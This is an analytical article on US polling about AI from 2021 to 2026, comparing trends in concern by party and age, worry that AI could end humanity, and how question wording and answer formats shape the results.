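In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts Republicans about 15 points higher. Concern had risen in both parties by 2023, to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. By June 2025 the gap had closed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives 51% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. A year later Democrats were more concerned than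 Republicans, at 56% to 49%, according to Roser. Since 2023, concern has risen 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 points among Republicans, which again leaves the national figure where it was.

The 7-point gap between the parties in 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the threshold for samples of this size is about 4 points. Other pollsters also find Democrats more worried, though the size of the gap varies.

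| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI will have a negative impact | 41% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov, September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

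The gap between the parties in the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey could be due to chance, because the survey included only 1,320 people in total. The gaps are widest on the strongest answers. Most Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but they were much less likely than Democrats to say they were "very" concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap on whether the risks are very serious. So the parties now differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry at all.

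Young adults lean Democratic, but the change by party is too small to explain the change by age. If two-thirds of adults under 30 were Democrats and one-third Republicans, and each party's young members had moved as much as the party did, concern among the young would have risen by about 3 points since 2023 instead of the actual 13.

### What the other repeated questions found

None of the other repeated questions was asked before 2023 in a form that could confirm the jump in Pew's results. They do cover the period after the jump, when Pew's results levelled off, and their results changed more than Pew's did.

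Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. They survey the Gallup Panel, which is not opt-in, and the samples are large (5,835 adults in 2024 and 3,270 in May 2026). In 2023, 40% said AI does more harm. The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) reported that this share had fallen to 31%, while the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly had risen by 10 points to 31%. Both trends reversed in 2026, when the share who said AI does more harm rose to 39% and trust fell to 27%.

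Young adults accounted for little of that improvement. According to Gallup, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If they are a fifth of adults, the share among people aged 30 and over must have been about 43% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. So the improvement was among older people, and about half of it was gone by 2026.

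Quinnipiac's repeated questions cover a shorter period but show larger changes. The pollsters surveyed people by random telephone dialling in April 2025 and March 2026. The results below are from Quinnipiac University (2026).

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more good than harm in day-to-day life | 38% | 34% | −4 |
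| No opinion on day-to-day life | 18% | 11% | −7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| Worried that AI may make own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% | +9 |

The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the April one was similar, changes of more than about 5 points in the full sample are unlikely to be chance. Much of the increase on day-to-day life came from people who had no opinion the year before. The increase reflects more than undecided people making up their minds in the same proportions as everyone else, because the share expecting more harm also rose among people who gave an opinion, from 54% to 62%. On education, that share rose from 63% to 70%.

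When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the question on day-to-day life in September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Opinion had therefore stayed at its new level for six months, despite the summer's news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

The rise comes at a different time in YouGov's series. YouGov asks adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative. YouGov (2025) reported that the share expecting negative effects rose 13 points in about six months, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% at the end of June. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) shows 46% at the start of April 2026, so concern had levelled off.

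Respondents to the June 2025 survey seem to have been unusually pessimistic. That month 26% expected positive effects, compared with 32% six weeks later in YouGov's *Survey* (2025) and 31% in April 2026. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around 4 points, so chance could easily explain part of the difference. The increase since December 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone, but it may be closer to 10 points than to 13.

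YouGov also runs polls for *The Economist* that ask about AI's effects on society but offer different answer options, including "equally positive and negative". In one such poll in March 2026, 47% of respondents expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 16% expected mostly or entirely positive ones (YouGov, 2026). The negative share is almost the same as in the other series, but the positive share is half as large, so combining the two series would falsely show a sharp fall in optimism.

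### Where the series agree and where they conflict

The series are easiest to compare from spring or early summer 2025 to the same time in 2026, the only year they all cover.

| Question | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | 41% | 46% | +5 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% | 39% | +8 |
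| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | +11 |

All four changes are in the same direction. The first two are small enough to be sampling error, but the other two are too large. The Pew and Gallup changes differ by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so that difference is also unlikely to be due to chance.

The series conflict more before 2025, when their trends differ even in direction. Between 2023 and 2025, the share expecting more harm fell by 9 points at Gallup, while concern at Pew fell by 2, which is within sampling error. YouGov recorded a 13-point increase between December 2024 and June 2025, while Pew's readings were 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

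Pew and Gallup agree that people under 30 have become more pessimistic about AI. From 2024 to 2026, the share giving the pessimistic answer rose 16 points in Pew's surveys and 20 points in Gallup's, with a large rise each year. Their disagreement is almost entirely about older adults. Among people aged 30 and over, Gallup's figures imply a rise of about 7 points between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's imply a rise of less than 1 point.

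In Research!America's January 2026 survey, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 said that AI presented risks to their quality of life rather than potential to improve it, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. If that gap is real, the rise that Pew and Gallup found may be concentrated among people of college age rather than among young adults in general. The survey was a commercial online poll, so the age groups were probably small, and the result is worth checking against Pew's data.

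Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac also all found more Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. The share rose from 64% to 71% at Pew between 2024 and 2026, and from 73% to 79% at Gallup between 2025 and 2026, alongside the 14-point rise at Quinnipiac. In both the Pew and Gallup surveys, the share rose most among under-30s, from 61% to 73% at Pew and from 62% to 75% at Gallup.

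### Possible explanations

The 2023 jump in concern was about equally large in both parties and at every age, so any explanation for it has to apply across all these groups. The arrival of chatbots and the public warnings that followed both fit, but surveys taken eight months apart cannot separate their effects. Changes since 2023 differ from group to group and need other explanations.

When the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good fell in 2024, Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, said in a release from Bentley University and Gallup (2024) that concerns about harm had decreased as Americans became more familiar with AI. That explanation no longer fits, because opinion got worse between 2024 and 2026 even as the share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%. Use of AI grew as well. The share of Americans who had used it to research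 a topic rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's two surveys, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024.

Frequent AI users tend to view it more favorably. In a June 2025 YouGov survey, 51% of weekly AI users expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. But enthusiasts are more likely to use AI in the first place, so this doesn't show that using it makes people less worried. Young people use chatbots a lot, yet they have become more pessimistic faster than any other age group.

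Fear for jobs is a better explanation for the young. Job losses were already the most common reason for concern in 2021, and under-30s have become much more likely to expect them, at an age when people are looking for their first proper job. Fear for jobs is a weaker explanation for other groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% between 2024 and 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Evidently people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still become less concerned about it, perhaps because they expect to retire before it affects their own jobs.

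Worry about one's own job also shows a less clear trend than forecasts for the country. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people who were worried fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. In YouGov's surveys, where the question also mentions cuts in hours, the share has been between 34% and 36% every time since July 2023. The share of YouGov's workers who expect AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. There is no obvious reason for workers to have become so much more hopeful and then changed their minds within two years, and each of these figures comes from only about half the sample.

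Party loyalty probably explains much of the reversal between Democrats and Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 with a policy of promoting AI and removing rules on it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll on company reputations, the two parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Trust in regulation has followed a similar course. By March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt as a change from earlier years.

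This explanation applies only to the period since 2023, because concern among Democrats had already risen by 15 points while a Democrat was president. Republicans have not become more positive about AI on every measure, either. In Gallup's surveys, their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group, though they were still the most trusting.

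Some of the changes Gallup found may have little to do with AI. The questions are part of a survey about business, and the public's view of business followed a similar path. Gallup (2026) reports that 61% of Americans saw businesses as a positive force in people's lives in 2026, down from 65% the year before, after four years of gains. People who are annoyed with companies may well judge AI more harshly because companies sell it. But a 4-point fall in positive views of business is unlikely to have caused the whole 8-point rise in the share expecting more harm from AI.

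Pew's plateau may also be partly due to its answer options. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now alarmed gives the same answer both times, so the question cannot measure deepening worry among people who were already concerned. That group has been half the population since 2023. Repeating a question with degrees of concern would show whether their worry has deepened. Quinnipiac asked such a question in March 2026, when 38% of adults were very concerned about AI and 42% were somewhat concerned, but did not ask it in 2025.

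## Are more people worried that AI could end humanity?

About as many Americans were worried about AI ending humanity in April 2026 (45%) as in April 2023 (46%). The share fell to 36% in between, then recovered. By September 2026, liberals were far more worried than in 2023, while conservatives were about as worried as before.

### YouGov's series

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The possible answers are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, and not sure. YouGov first asked this less than two weeks after an open letter called for a pause in AI development (YouGov, 2023), and asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the result for late 2024, and the latest national figure comes from YouGov (2026).

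| Fieldwork | People surveyed | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% |

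The share of people worried that AI could end humanity changed by 1 point between April 2023 and April 2026. Shorter comparisons can suggest a clear trend in either direction, because worry fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025 and rose by 9 points between December 2024 and April 2026.

Neither of the 9-point changes is likely to be due to chance. YouGov publishes the standard deviation of its weights, and when weights average 1, the design effect is roughly 1 plus the square of that number. In April 2026 the standard deviation was 0.809, so the design effect was 1 + 0.809², or 1.65. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(1.65 × 0.25 / 1,099), or 3.8 points, which matches the margin YouGov reports. YouGov (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.921 for March 2025, which makes the design effect 1.85 and the margin 4 points. If the other surveys had similar weights, the margin is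 about 4 points on the fall and 5 points on the rise. All of these surveys used an opt-in panel, so the margins are only a rough guide.

The smaller changes are less certain. The 3-point fall during 2023 and the 2-point rise after June 2025 are both within sampling error, and the 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is barely outside it. The third reading came a year after the second, so worry may have been even lower at some point in 2024.

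The pattern is much the same when people who were not sure are excluded. They made up 13% of respondents in April 2023 and 18% in April 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned fell from 53% in April 2023 to 43% in March 2025, then rose to 54% in April 2026.

Gallup's results make it more likely that the dip was real, because the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good also fell after 2023 and had almost recovered by 2026. But Pew's measure of general concern did not dip.

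### Could changes in the surveys explain the dip?

YouGov's 2023 survey covered all adults, but its surveys since March 2025 have covered only adult citizens. This change cannot explain a 9-point fall, because only roughly one adult in twelve is not a citizen. Non-citizens would have to be about 12 points more concerned than citizens for their exclusion to lower the result by even 1 point. YouGov also changed "AI" in the 2023 question to "artificial intelligence (AI)" in the later ones, which probably mattered even less.

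The questions asked before the one on extinction are a more serious concern. In March 2025, respondents had first rated fifteen other possible harms and said whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job because of AI. The April 2026 questionnaire was longer. If YouGov asked the questions in the order it published them, respondents had also considered whether AI might become conscious and who should be responsible when it encourages someone to harm themselves. The question just before the one on extinction would then have been whether they trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force.

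An order effect could therefore explain some of the 8-point rise between the two surveys. But YouGov had already recorded 6 points of that rise by June 2025, so questions added in 2026 cannot explain most of it.

YouGov also asked about fifteen other harms from AI. For fourteen of them, the share of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned changed by 4 points or less between March 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that the rise in concern about AI ending humanity was not just part of a general rise in anxiety about AI. Concern about job losses went from 77% to 76%, and concern about harmful weapons from 70% to 72%. The exception was concern about AI worsening mental health problems, which rose from 65% to 72%.

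The share of people who were "very concerned" rose by an average of 4 points across the fifteen harms, the same increase as for extinction. More than 70% of people were already worried about most of the other harms in 2025, so the total share concerned about them had less room to grow. Extinction was unusual mainly because so many people who had been unconcerned about it became at least somewhat concerned.

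### Who became more worried?

The table gives the share of each group that was very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

| Group | March 2025 | April 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |
| Aged 18–29 | 27% | 43% | +16 |
| Aged 30–44 | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| Aged 45–64 | 41% | 48% | +7 |
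| Aged 65 and over | 35% | 44% | +9 |

These changes have margins of error of 9 to 12 points, so only the rises among Democrats, Republicans and adults under 30 are clearly more than chance. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in March 2025 but were about as worried as the others a year later. Pew and Gallup also found that people under 30 became more pessimistic about AI over that year, so their increased worry about extinction was probably part of a broader change in their views.

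Liberals have become more worried that AI could end humanity, while conservatives have not. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on their 19-point rise would be about 10 points.

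Other polls from 2023 also found little political division. In a YouGov survey of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a radio station's report (WIOD, *Poll*, 2023).

Conservatives' worry probably did not stay near 45% throughout. Most conservatives are Republicans, and the share of Republicans who were concerned rose from 35% in March 2025 to 48% a year later. If conservatives followed the same path, their worry fell after 2023 and then came back, while liberals' worry recovered and kept rising.

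When the gap opened is less clear. Democrats were only 4 points more worried than Republicans in April 2026, while liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives in September. The gap could have widened over the summer. But many Democrats call themselves moderates, so a gap between liberals and conservatives could also have existed in April without appearing in the results by party. For example, if 60% of Democrats were liberals, and 61% of those liberals and 40% of the other Democrats were worried, 53% of all Democrats would be worried, about the same as in April.

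### Have beliefs about AI changed, or is it politics?

A liberal who was unconcerned in 2023 and is concerned now may have concluded that AI is more dangerous. Another may think the same about AI as before, but use the survey to express dislike of the president who promotes it or the companies that sell it. Political scientists call this expressive responding.

The timing fits a political explanation. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried under a Democratic president, and the gap appeared after Donald Trump returned to office. If developments in AI had caused the change, conservatives would probably also have become more worried since 2023, unless they heard much less about those developments.

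Democrats were also more worried than Republicans about risks besides extinction from AI. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Around the same time, YouGov (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. So part of the Democrats' worry may come from a wider distrust of technology, or of the people in charge of it.

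Another result makes it doubtful that people became more worried because they expected more powerful AI. Between March 2025 and April 2026, as worry rose, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so fell from 60% to 54%. Most arguments that AI could cause extinction depend on it becoming more capable than people, though respondents may have had something else in mind, such as weapons.

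However, party loyalty cannot explain everything. Republicans' worry about extinction rose by 13 points between March 2025 and April 2026, while a Republican president was promoting AI. If they had been answering out of loyalty, their worry should have fallen, as their general concern about AI did in Pew's surveys after 2023. Similar shares of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) also thought AI was moving too fast at the end of May 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

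Dislike of AI companies is a plausible reason for liberals' worry, but the evidence is thin. In March 2026, YouGov found that very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Liberals may be avoiding AI products because they dislike the companies, or they may just have less use for the products. People who avoid AI also don't necessarily fear it more. In 2023, YouGov found that frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who never used AI.

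The political explanation is also compatible with a real change in belief. A liberal may think AI has become more dangerous because the government has removed rules on it, or because they distrust the people who run the companies. That person now thinks the risk is higher, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed since 2023. A change of president would be a useful test. If liberals' worry then fell and conservatives' rose within a few months, without much change in AI, many people's answers had probably reflected who was in charge.

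For now, politics seems to best explain why liberals and conservatives diverged, but it doesn't explain well why worry rose in both parties after March 2025.

### Surveys that ask how likely extinction is

When YouGov asks people how "concerned" they are about AI ending humanity, their answers may reflect how likely they think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out this ambiguity and asked about worry and likelihood separately in its April 2023 poll. It surveyed 2,444 American adults from the opt-in site Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the population.

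Seventy-two percent of respondents said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next 10 years, and 22% thought it was within the next 50. When asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

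Everyday worry about AI was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. The researchers suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. If the same is true of YouGov's respondents, some who say they are concerned about extinction may be expressing a general unease about AI.

The Rethink Priorities researchers also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish. They asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's.

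In a later Yahoo/YouGov poll, reported by the news site Android Central (2025), most respondents thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least a tenth must have agreed with both statements. AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but some people may also call almost any prediction "somewhat likely" when a pollster suggests it.

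The table includes a YouGov question on likelihood from April 2023 for comparison.

| Survey | Who answered | What they thought likely | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Adults | AI causes extinction (at least somewhat likely) | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | AI causes extinction within 10 years (at least moderately likely) | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Same adults | AI causes extinction within 50 years (at least moderately likely) | 22% |
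| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI destroys humanity | More than half |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |

Only the two Rethink Priorities results are fully comparable, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. They show how much a deadline affects people's answers, but not how opinion has changed over time.

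The two YouGov polls come closest to a comparison over time. Neither set a deadline, and more people expected disaster in 2025 than in 2023. However, "destroy humanity" is vaguer than causing extinction and could include a ruined civilisation with some survivors, so the increase is at most a weak sign that more people had come to think extinction likely.

The Argument's poll found 27%, compared with a majority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll seven months earlier. This gap is more likely to come from the different questions, and from surveying voters instead of all adults, than from a large drop in worry. YouGov's repeated question on concern showed no such drop, going from 43% to 45% between June 2025 and April 2026. The 27% is also not evidence of a rise from the 22% that Rethink Priorities found in 2023, because that question had a 50-year limit and a different set of answers.

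The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. This would explain how people can think extinction is likely without making AI a priority. It also fits the low level of daily worry in the Rethink Priorities poll three years earlier.

Rethink Priorities cites its own earlier survey of Americans, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call extinction unlikely and still be very concerned about it. In 2024, the organisation asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction, without suggesting any, and 9% named AI. About 17% had chosen AI or robots when YouGov offered Britons a list, so some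 people seem to consider the possibility only when a pollster raises it.

Even YouGov's questions about concern are not interchangeable. In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of adults were concerned that AI "could pose a threat to humanity". Adding that figure to the series between June 2025 and April 2026 would create a 34-point jump followed by a 32-point fall. The question about "a technology" ending the human race doesn't belong in the series either. Anyone worried that AI could do this should also be worried that a technology could, but only 41% were, 4 points lower than the figure for AI a month later. Chance could explain that difference, or naming AI may have brought a particular threat to mind.

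### What the repeated question supports by itself

YouGov's series is good evidence that stated worry about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024 and then recovered. It does not show that more Americans were worried in April 2026 than three years earlier, because the net change was −1 point with a margin of error of about 4. So the increase that Monmouth found between 2015 and 2023 had not clearly continued by spring 2026.

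The September 2026 results could change this. If liberals are slightly more than a quarter of adults, the 19-point rise in worry among them since 2023 would add about 5 points to the national share. Worry would then be higher than in 2023 unless it had fallen among moderates. The 73% that the Quinnipiac University Poll reported the same month cannot show whether worry has risen, because the poll had no earlier result from a question with the same wording.

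## How much do the wording and answer format change the result?

The answer format can change a result far more than small changes in wording. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Less than two months later, YouGov gave a similar sample from the same panel a list of possible causes of extinction and asked them to choose up to three of the most likely, and 16% chose AI. By contrast, when YouGov changed the order and framing of its questions in April 2023, concern stayed at 46%.

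The effects of wording and answer format make it hard to say what share of people "really" fear AI. They create a false trend only if the question, or what people understand by it, changes between surveys.

### Order and framing

YouGov asked three questions in its first poll on AI and extinction, at the start of April 2023. The first was how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and the second was whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The second question quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the open letter calling for the pause. The third was how concerned people were about AI ending the human race, so the letter's language could have alarmed them before they answered it.

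After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a reworked poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. People first said how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about that. AI then appeared as one of nine possible causes. Those who said AI could not possibly end humanity were not asked how concerned they were about it doing so.

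The result hardly changed. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second. The 10% who had answered "impossible" were not asked about concern, so about 51% of those who were asked were concerned.

The simplest explanation is that the earlier questions had little influence. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the letter's warning should have lowered concern, while several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. The second poll also had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have missed a small effect. A split-ballot experiment, which would have given half the sample the old order and half the new, would have been a better test. Still, the letter's wording probably added little to the original 46%.

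YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment on the pause question, randomly giving each person one of three versions: a plain question, the original that mentioned the letter, or the original plus a sentence about critics who said the letter overstated the risks. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked its own version, telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and that others disagreed.

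| Version of the pause question | Support | Oppose | Support among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll: letter | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll: plain question | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll: letter | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll: letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities: leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

YouGov's experiment was too small to establish its conclusion that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is at least 7.5 points, so the letter could have added 6 or 7 points to support without the poll detecting it. The versions were also fairly similar, and the result may not hold for campaign-funded polls, which can give one side's case at much greater length.

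The biggest difference within YouGov's own results is between answers to the same question in two polls. Support for the version with the letter fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Unlike in the first poll, people answered the question after considering nuclear war, pandemics and other ways humanity could end, which may have made AI seem less urgent by comparison. The letter was also a week older by then.

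### More people feared AI than feared extinction

In the reworked poll, before YouGov had mentioned any causes, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. A few questions later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it. This looks impossible, because anyone worried about AI ending the human race should also be worried about the human race ending.

The 3-point gap could be chance, but the gap was much larger for other causes. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, nearly twice as many as were concerned about extinction in general.

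YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. A nuclear war is easier to picture than "the end of the human race". The order of the questions may also have contributed, because the general question came first and people may have become more concerned as they went through the list. Either way, naming a cause seems to raise stated concern, so some of the 46% for AI probably comes from YouGov mentioning it.

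Comparisons between the nine causes are less affected, because YouGov named all of them. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of an act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.

### How likely, or how bad?

YouGov's list of causes can help examine the ambiguity that Rethink Priorities had pointed out in the word "concerned". Concern ranged from 25% to 66% across the nine causes, even though the human race ends in each case. If people were only saying how bad the outcome would be, all nine should have got about the same result.

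Likelihood must therefore be a large part of what people mean by concern. The table compares the share who were at least somewhat concerned about a cause with the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
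| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Concern and perceived likelihood usually go together, but they aren't the same. For five of the six causes, the shares for concern and likelihood are within 5 points of each other. The exception is an act of God, which many people expected but weren't concerned about. Some may believe that God will end the world and see no reason to fear it. Others may have been thinking of the very distant future, since the question had no deadline.

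The AI figures of 46% and 44% are close, but different people may have given the two answers. Concern could therefore rise without more people thinking extinction is likely.

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey for GovAI avoided conflating likelihood and damage by asking about each separately. A pollster who repeated both questions could tell whether views on likelihood or on damage had changed.

### Percentages and odds

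When a survey asks people for a number, the form of the number can change the answer enormously, even though a number seems more precise than a statement of how concerned they are. The clearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Williams notes that the institute also surveyed college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States.

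The 912 graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance" and showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
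|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People's views of the future don't change that much between two surveys. Many of the graduates probably had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was possible but very unlikely. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks suitably low. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may choose one in many millions to express the same feeling.

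The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its survey cannot separate their effects. The examples may well account for most of the difference, since both medians are close to the 1 in 10 million given in the newborn example. To separate the effects, a pollster would need to randomly assign people to four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with examples shown to one group in each pair.

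Both formats have drawbacks. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that percentages are awkward for chances below 1% because they need decimals. A person who believes the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%. But people make mistakes with the "1 in X" format too, and may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. If some of the graduates wrote a large X to express a large risk, their answers would have pulled the median down.

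Answer scales can also keep respondents from giving very low estimates. The lowest option in the 2018 GovAI survey was "less than 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5%. A respondent who put the chance of widespread harm from AI at one in 30 million would have been counted the same as someone who put it at one in 40.

Relative estimates changed less with the answer format. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they used percentages, and 50% when they used odds. These are ratios of medians, so they don't show how any individual divided the risk, but they suggest that people had a steadier idea of AI's share of the risk than of how large the risk was.

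The views of the specialists and superforecasters in the tournament were much harder to change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. A government that wants to know how probable the public thinks extinction is should not rely on a single percentage from people who have never considered the question.

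### Middle answers and "not sure"

Most questions on general concern offer a positive and a negative answer, and some also offer one in between. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, leaving out opt-in panels, and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the majority depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

| Survey in 2026 | Middle answer | Negative | Middle | Positive |
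|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Equally concerned and excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Equal amounts of harm and good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Apparently none | 55% | – | 34% |

Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times as high as Pew's or Gallup's, yet its negative share was also the highest. There were almost six negative answers for each positive one at Pew, more than four at Gallup and fewer than two at Quinnipiac. These ratios would be similar if middle answers drew from both sides in equal proportion, so people with mildly positive views may be especially likely to choose a middle answer when they can. But the questions also differed in subject. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, where AI may seem more useful than it does for society.

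In the fifth survey, in October, the polling firm Ipsos asked how strong people's views were. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". That imbalance cannot come from mildly positive people choosing a middle answer, so the answer options alone don't explain the negative majority.

In August 2025, YouGov asked the same people two questions with different middle answers. When asked how they felt about AI, 33% chose "neither positive nor negative" and 3% did not know. When asked whether AI's benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks, 20% said they were about equal and 19% did not know. On both questions, about 25% gave the positive answer and about 37% the negative one. Many of the people without a firm opinion apparently picked whichever uncommitted answer suited the question.

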